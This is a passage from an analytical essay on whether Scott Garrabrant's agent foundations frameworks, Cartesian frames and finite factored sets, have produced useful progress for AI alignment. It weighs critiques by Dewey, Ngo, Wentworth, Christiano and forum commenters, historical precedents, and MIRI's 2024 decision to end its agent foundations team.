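5. A small group of researchers can work out the missing concepts in time and pass them on to the people who build AI.

Anyone who accepts all five has a reason to support conceptual research with no immediate use. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, is quoted in the update as saying that without the idea of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". Soares doesn't expect machine learning researchers to use logical induction. He regards the theory as evidence of progress rather than the progress itself, because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

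By that standard, both frameworks count as progress. Researchers usually modelled what an agent observes by giving it an input channel, and Garrabrant found a definition of observation that doesn't need one. But the argument is about optimisation and aiming, and neither framework defines these. Even if they had succeeded completely, they would have supplied only part of the vocabulary for a theory of goals, and somebody would still have had to develop the theory.

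Garrabrant thinks some concepts have to be clarified before others. He told AXRP that when the pieces of a theory don't fit together, he looks one level deeper, at what they are made of. His colleague Abram Demski was building on logical induction, which takes time for granted, but Garrabrant wanted to understand time first. He also thinks abstract work can be useful in ways nobody planned. He had been studying time and decision theory when he "stumbled into" a possible way to identify good concepts.

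This helps explain why Garrabrant cared more about the perspective behind Cartesian frames than about their mathematics. A perspective can carry over to problems that the original theorems don't cover. The drawback is that there is always a more basic question to ask, and he gives no rule for when to return to the original problem.

### Will real AI systems fit the theory?

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder, published a critique of MIRI's research on "highly reliable agent design", an attempt to describe good reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. The critique came three years before Cartesian frames, so it doesn't mention either framework.

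Dewey agreed with MIRI that theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying and that mistakes in an advanced AI system could be catastrophic, but he doubted that a better theory would describe the systems people actually built. He found no case where a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it. Very few AI researchers supported the work. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student had reviewed some of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, and their reviews suggested that the research had little potential to reduce the risks.

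Dewey also thought it would be better to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If the training worked, a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that humans had endorsed, so nobody would need a formal theory of reasoning first. This challenges the second premise of MIRI's argument. He put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help at about 20 per cent if there were little other alignment research, and about 10 per cent given the alternatives. He still wanted Open Philanthropy to fund some of the work, partly because few others would.

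Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. He thought Bayes, Shannon, Turing and Pearl were better examples of what basic theory can do. Pearl is an awkward example for factored sets, though. Garrabrant presented them as a possible successor to Pearl's theory, but that theory gives people procedures they can run on data, and factored sets still have no practical equivalent.

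Only part of Dewey's critique applies to the two frameworks. He worried that an ideal theory of reasoning would take too many resources to use and would lose its good properties when approximated. Cartesian frames and factored sets don't prescribe how an agent should reason, so they have no such ideal to approximate. But Dewey also argued that if theories of this kind were going to apply to advanced AI, some early results should already apply to current systems. Neither framework has produced such a result.

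Richard Ngo raised a related doubt in 2018 about "realism about rationality", his name for the view that intelligence obeys simple, general laws, much as the planets do. A commenter defended this view with a story about two groups of early astronomers. One group insists that the planets move in circles, and the other says that nature is too messy for any simple rule. The first group is wrong, but its successors discover the real laws. Ngo answered that the story works because planetary motion is easy to formalise. He said that people who study what makes a start-up succeed do better with experiments, and that a group that began with elegant equations might spend years refining unjustified simplifications.

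In a 2025 comment, Ngo wrote that he now basically endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised, and that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. The view has lost a prominent critic, but he didn't explain what had persuaded him, so his reversal adds no argument for it.

Factored sets depend on this kind of realism more than Cartesian frames do. Cartesian frames can describe messy and tidy systems equally well, but they predict little about either. Factored sets are riskier because they are useful for inference only if the world contains independent basic facts that explain the independences we observe. If intelligence turned out to be more like a start-up than a planet, temporal inference with factored sets would lose much more of its value than the definition of control in Cartesian frames.

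### Asking about agents or about AI

In 2021 John Wentworth, an independent researcher, published a plan for AI alignment that began with sorting out "our fundamental confusions about agency". He compared improving existing alignment methods by trial and error to trying to reach the moon by building better gliders, which would fly further but never get anyone into space. Wentworth therefore accepted the case for deconfusion, but he complained that MIRI had asked slightly the wrong questions.

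Wentworth wrote that MIRI had mostly asked how to build an AI with certain guarantees, when it should have asked how agents work in general. One of his examples was MIRI's research on agents that choose by proving theorems about their own actions. Nobody trying to understand how a bacterium makes decisions would start there. Another was its work on "tiling agents", which build copies of themselves. Wentworth saw self-copying as a simple model of evolution that researchers could check against real organisms, but MIRI had studied it through proof systems that reason about their successors.

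Garrabrant disagreed in the comments. He thought MIRI had been studying agency in general all along, and that its papers leaned towards AI partly because of what it chose to write up. If the two programmes were so similar, he argued, Wentworth should treat MIRI's lack of progress as evidence about his own chances, at least as much as if MIRI had been doing the same work as him for half as long. Garrabrant didn't think this was a large adjustment, since MIRI had averaged only about four publicly visible researchers on agent foundations over the previous decade, and about 40 person-years is little for a new field.

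Wentworth answered that the general theory had been in the background for most of MIRI's history, but had not been its main goal. His criticism fits Garrabrant's frameworks less well than the older research, because the frameworks can describe a person carrying an umbrella or a sales department without mentioning AI or proofs. One commenter who agreed with the criticism of MIRI thought Cartesian frames were the best work it had done in this direction.

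Wentworth also wanted to know whether a bacterium is an agent and what its model of the world is. Another commenter doubted that such questions had clear answers, and compared a bacterium swimming towards sugar to a bubble "maximizing" its volume in boiling water. Cartesian frames can't distinguish the two, because we can write a matrix for the bubble as easily as for the bacterium, and neither matrix will contain a model of the world. Garrabrant intended something like this for factored sets, and told AXRP that he wanted definitions that don't require us to decide first what counts as an agent. That makes the definitions more general, but it leaves Wentworth's questions open.

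Paul Christiano's assessment is more useful here because he was answering a question specifically about Cartesian frames. His writing was the main basis for the approach that Dewey preferred to MIRI's, so he had no obvious reason to favour the frameworks. In a 2021 question-and-answer session, he said such work sometimes helped him think about reasoners, especially logical inductors and "to a lesser extent cartesian frames", by giving him examples or a way to make sense of a messy system.

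Christiano would still have significantly preferred work that was "more directly going for the throat" and took up other problems when they arose. He ranked agent foundations above research on the incentives that causal diagrams reveal, but below research on learning theory by Vanessa Kosoy and others, because he liked well-posed problems that engage some of the real difficulties of alignment. He warned that all his answers that day were half-baked, so the exact order shouldn't carry much weight.

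Christiano would rather start from an application and clear up confusions as they get in the way, whereas Garrabrant starts from the confusion and hopes that applications will follow. Both methods have risks, as Garrabrant's own example of myopia shows. Researchers who try to build a short-sighted AI may waste years because nobody knows what "short-sighted" should mean, but if they study time first, they may find a good definition of "before" that has no bearing on short-sightedness.

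### Can deconfusion fail visibly?

It is hard to tell when a concept has failed. MIRI conceded in 2018 that people would have to judge its progress mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. Soares added that the answer to a confusion often sounds obvious once stated, which makes it hard to present as an impressive result. Trivial ideas also sound obvious, so the two can be hard to tell apart.

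In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) defends research without experiments. He works in the field by reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and he sees no experiment that would help. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and need only to understand it, just as the axioms of arithmetic already settle many conjectures that nobody has proved.

The most popular comment on Altair's post came from a self-described outsider whose account is now anonymous. The commenter argued that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, there are a vast number of similar-looking ones that don't, and only testing them against reality can tell them apart. Powerful AI agents may not exist yet, but humans and current AI models do, and the commenter thought a theory of agency should be able to explain in which respects they behave like agents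 and in which they don't. If it can't, the commenter saw no reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI systems, which may be just as messy.

Altair replied that by "experiments" he hadn't meant all contact with reality. He said he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched the world, and that he intended to apply his theory once it made strong claims. After more than three years he didn't yet have such a theory, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. This is a reasonable defence of early research, but it lets an author put off testing a theory for as long as they consider it unfinished.

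Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, saying that researchers in both choose subjects that nobody can test. Altair denied this and named Garrabrant among the researchers who don't mainly reason about idealised superintelligent systems. The comparison does seem wrong for these two frameworks, which haven't been tested but whose subject doesn't prevent it. They deal with umbrellas, coins and pairs of bits, and anyone could try temporal inference on data today.

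The thread also contains one prediction from neighbouring theory. Cole Wyeth had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, on data from a "universal distribution", an idealised source that favours patterns short programs can produce. They apparently did. Wyeth called the connection to the theory very loose, and the prediction has nothing to do with frames or factored sets, but it shows that abstract ideas about reasoning can lead to a test on current models.

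Factored sets have also been tested in a different way, by checking a definition against a case whose answer is already known. One test, in Garrabrant's talk *Finite Factored Sets*, uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. If the factors are the cells of the starting board, a cell's history after one step is a square of 9 starting cells, and after two steps it is a square of 25. The smaller square lies inside the larger one exactly when the first cell can influence the second, so defining "before" as one history lying inside another gives the right answer without referring to a clock. Garrabrant also built small patterns to check that every starting cell in a cell's history could affect that cell's state.

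That result could have come out wrong, so it is some evidence for the definition. But Garrabrant agreed with a commenter that the same computations have an "obnoxious number" of other factorizations, each with its own order. The definition gives the right answer here because he chose the right factors.

Other cases, such as height and age or Alice's forgotten envelope, went badly. Garrabrant had a defensible reply to each, but nobody had said beforehand which odd results would count against the definition and which would count as discoveries about time.

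Garrabrant holds ideas to a lenient standard. He told AXRP that if an idea is fruitful but wrong in many ways, he lets it stay wrong when correcting it would stop it from being fruitful. By that standard Cartesian frames succeeded, since dissatisfaction with them led him to factored sets. The standard makes sense for finding ideas but is a poor way to decide whether to fund them, because a misleading idea can be fruitful for years.

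It is hard to judge progress by whether a researcher feels less confused. Garrabrant said that factored sets had left him more confused about what an agent is. He used to think of agency as a kind of time travel, in which a future dinner causes a trip to the shop because the agent plans for it. That idea made less sense to him once he had a stricter notion of time. He vaguely hoped to rescue it by defining agents as systems whose internal order of events disagrees with the order in physics. His confusion could be a setback, or it could mean that his earlier definition was already muddled and he noticed only when he examined it. It would be easier to call this progress if a better definition had followed, but his later essay on counterfactable events took up a different problem.

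Other work in the field has failed more clearly. In 2018 MIRI described new research directions that aimed at deconfusion by building software, and Soares wrote that none of the people involved expected the work "to die soon". Two years later he announced that it had largely failed. So deconfusion can fail visibly, at least to the people doing it, though outsiders could not check Soares's judgement because MIRI had kept most of the work private.

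Wentworth predicted that within about five years, researchers working on agency and alignment would go from not knowing what questions to ask to having a general roadmap and tools. That period is now ending. A reply to Altair's post, *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, noted that the discussion hadn't even settled what agent foundations is. In June 2026, Fernand0's *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations* offered thoughts on what the field could be "if it turns out to be something". The forecast seems to have been too optimistic for the field as a whole, though Wentworth had allowed that he might have a workable paradigm that nobody else had adopted.

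Defining "paradigm" would make such forecasts more precise. In the 2024 dialogue *Empirical vs mathematical joints of nature*, Alex and Elizabeth suggest that a paradigm could simply be a set of methods that people generally agree solve problems. For the few people who study factored sets, working out histories to find structural independences comes close to this. No group of researchers uses a comparable method for Cartesian frames.

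### Do the historical precedents support it?

Defenders of conceptual research often appeal to history. MIRI's main example is electromagnetism, where Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with observations and intuitions that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations. It also cites Archimedes, who did useful work in calculus long before it was a formal subject, and Cantor's work on infinity. In the debate on Altair's post, the commenter aysja added Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction about the structure of hereditary material.

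These examples are less alike than they look. Faraday's pages were laboratory notes, so Maxwell was clarifying a large body of experimental evidence. In Archimedes' case, the formal theory took almost two thousand years to arrive, which is worrying for anyone with a deadline. Cantor is probably the best match for Garrabrant, since he replaced a muddled idea with precise definitions and needed no experiments. But mathematicians could use Cantor's definitions on problems they already had.

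Altair relied most on the example of Alan Turing, who he said had worked out the theory of computation to build better computers. Two commenters doubted this. Turing's theory came before his practical work on machines, and one commenter recalled that Turing developed it to answer David Hilbert's question in pure mathematics of whether a mechanical procedure could settle every question of a certain logical kind. Altair acknowledged that he wasn't very confident about the history.

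The correction weakens Altair's claim about Turing's motives, but it also makes Turing's work an example of abstract research that proved immensely useful without aiming at any use. Turing's case also differs from Garrabrant's because Hilbert's question was precise enough for everyone to tell when Turing had answered it, while "What is an agent?" is not that precise. Extending the fundamental theorem to infinite sets was a precise problem like Hilbert's, and Mayer made real progress on it.

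Altair's critic objected to arguing from famous successes at all. If historians can name twenty conceptual advances that later turned out to be essential, the list would look the same whether forty people had tried to make such advances or forty thousand, because nobody writes histories of elegant theories that led nowhere. The critic also thought computation might be an unusually lucky case, because it is an intuitive idea that happened to have a simple formal definition, and many intuitive ideas don't have one.

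aysja replied that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that a low success rate can be acceptable if the successes are valuable enough. Both points are correct. The critic answered that a failed experiment at least tells people to drop a theory, whereas someone can go on proving theorems about an irrelevant definition forever. Mateusz Bagiński, who liked the post, took a position between the two. The theory of agents might resemble the theory of computation, or it might resemble the study of complex systems, where people often have to observe a pattern before they can explain it. For example, biologists knew how animals' energy use varies with body size before anyone derived the pattern from the networks that carry resources around the body. Bagiński regarded the choice between these two models as an open question.

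A fairer test would look at projects listed before anyone knew how they would turn out. MIRI's record is a small sample of this kind. Its conceptual research earned some respect from outsiders. Dewey was sceptical about the work's value for AI, but he was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant step forward for philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously told him so. On the other hand, MIRI abandoned its software-based research. Cartesian frames and factored sets fall somewhere between these cases, and the sample is too small to give a reliable success rate.

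### Is private usefulness a result?

Christiano's answer is evidence that Cartesian frames helped at least one accomplished researcher outside MIRI. Ben Pace and Rohin Shah also wrote about what they had learned from frames. None of the three published new theorems about frames, so a list of theorems and applications would omit what they gained.

Whether this counts as a result depends on what the research was for. If the aim was to make a few good researchers think more clearly, their own accounts are the most direct evidence. But MIRI's argument also relies on clarity passing from person to person, as Cantor's ideas reached Soares, until the people who build AI have it. Soares compared most of MIRI's research at the time to Faraday's notes, which other scientists could safely ignore until someone had condensed them. Garrabrant's frameworks are past that stage. Their definitions are short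 and public, and other people have written good introductions, so it is fair to expect some of the clarity to have spread.

Shah's account is also more specific than Christiano's. Shah names a concept that he came to understand differently, while Christiano describes two ways such work helps him but doesn't name a problem that frames helped him solve. A critic could reasonably say that almost any well-made formalism is a source of examples. But Christiano was comparing frames with other theories he knew well, and he could easily have said that frames hadn't helped.

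Christiano's comments on *Finite Factored Sets* show how hard it is to say exactly what one person has conveyed to another. He explained the theory in terms of causal graphs for readers with a background similar to his. Garrabrant found the explanation really helpful, and the reader who disliked combinatorics said it made the theory more accessible to him.

But Christiano also wrote that the contrast between factored sets and a given list of variables had struck him as "basically a red herring". He understood the mathematics and found it interesting, but he didn't take away what Garrabrant considered the main point. If the theory's contribution is to clarify concepts, it matters whether people who have studied it understand those concepts in the same way.

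Private usefulness therefore seems to be a real result, but a small one unless it spreads. It is also hard to compare with the alternatives, because Christiano might have gained as much from another month on his own problems, and nobody can observe what he would have thought of.

### What a deadline changes

Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024 to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time, because AI capabilities had progressed so quickly. Two of the main advocates of deconfusion had thus come to doubt the last premise of their argument, that researchers can work out the missing concepts soon enough. The announcement didn't single out Cartesian frames or factored sets as failures.

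Short timelines leave theorists less time, and they also make conceptual research less likely to fit the AI that gets built, as Dewey pointed out in 2017. If advanced AI arrives soon, it will probably resemble existing machine learning systems, which MIRI's theories describe least well.

One reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) thought MIRI had drawn the wrong conclusion. MIRI was by then campaigning to halt progress towards superintelligent AI, and a pause is valuable only if people use the extra time. The reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause wouldn't sponsor the research the pause was meant to make room for. This is a good argument for keeping some conceptual research going, since a field that disappears can take years to rebuild, but it doesn't show that frames or factored sets are the right research to keep.

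Some people in the field accept most of the pessimism and carry on anyway. *My research agenda in agent foundations* grants that one more person would do more good by slowing down AI than by working on agent foundations. Its author stays in the field because the difference isn't large enough to outweigh their talent for theory. By this reasoning, Garrabrant may have been right to develop his frameworks even if recruiting many others to the same work would be a mistake.

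AI systems that can prove difficult theorems make progress even harder to judge, though the 2025 debate didn't consider them. They should make it much easier to answer precise questions, such as whether temporal inference is decidable or how to find a complete set of axioms. Settling either would no longer take two years of a mathematician's time. Theorems would then be weaker evidence that a framework is worth studying, because people could produce them for almost any framework.

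Choosing the definitions is the harder part of deconfusion, and the effect there is less clear. Altair describes much of his work as coming before there is any theorem to prove, and a system that proves theorems can't by itself show that a definition captures what we mean by an agent. But it could quickly work out a definition's consequences, including those that count against it. Garrabrant needed readers to tell him about height and age, and about the envelope. If researchers could find such cases in an afternoon, they could reject bad definitions sooner, and critics would have less reason to complain that conceptual research has no feedback.
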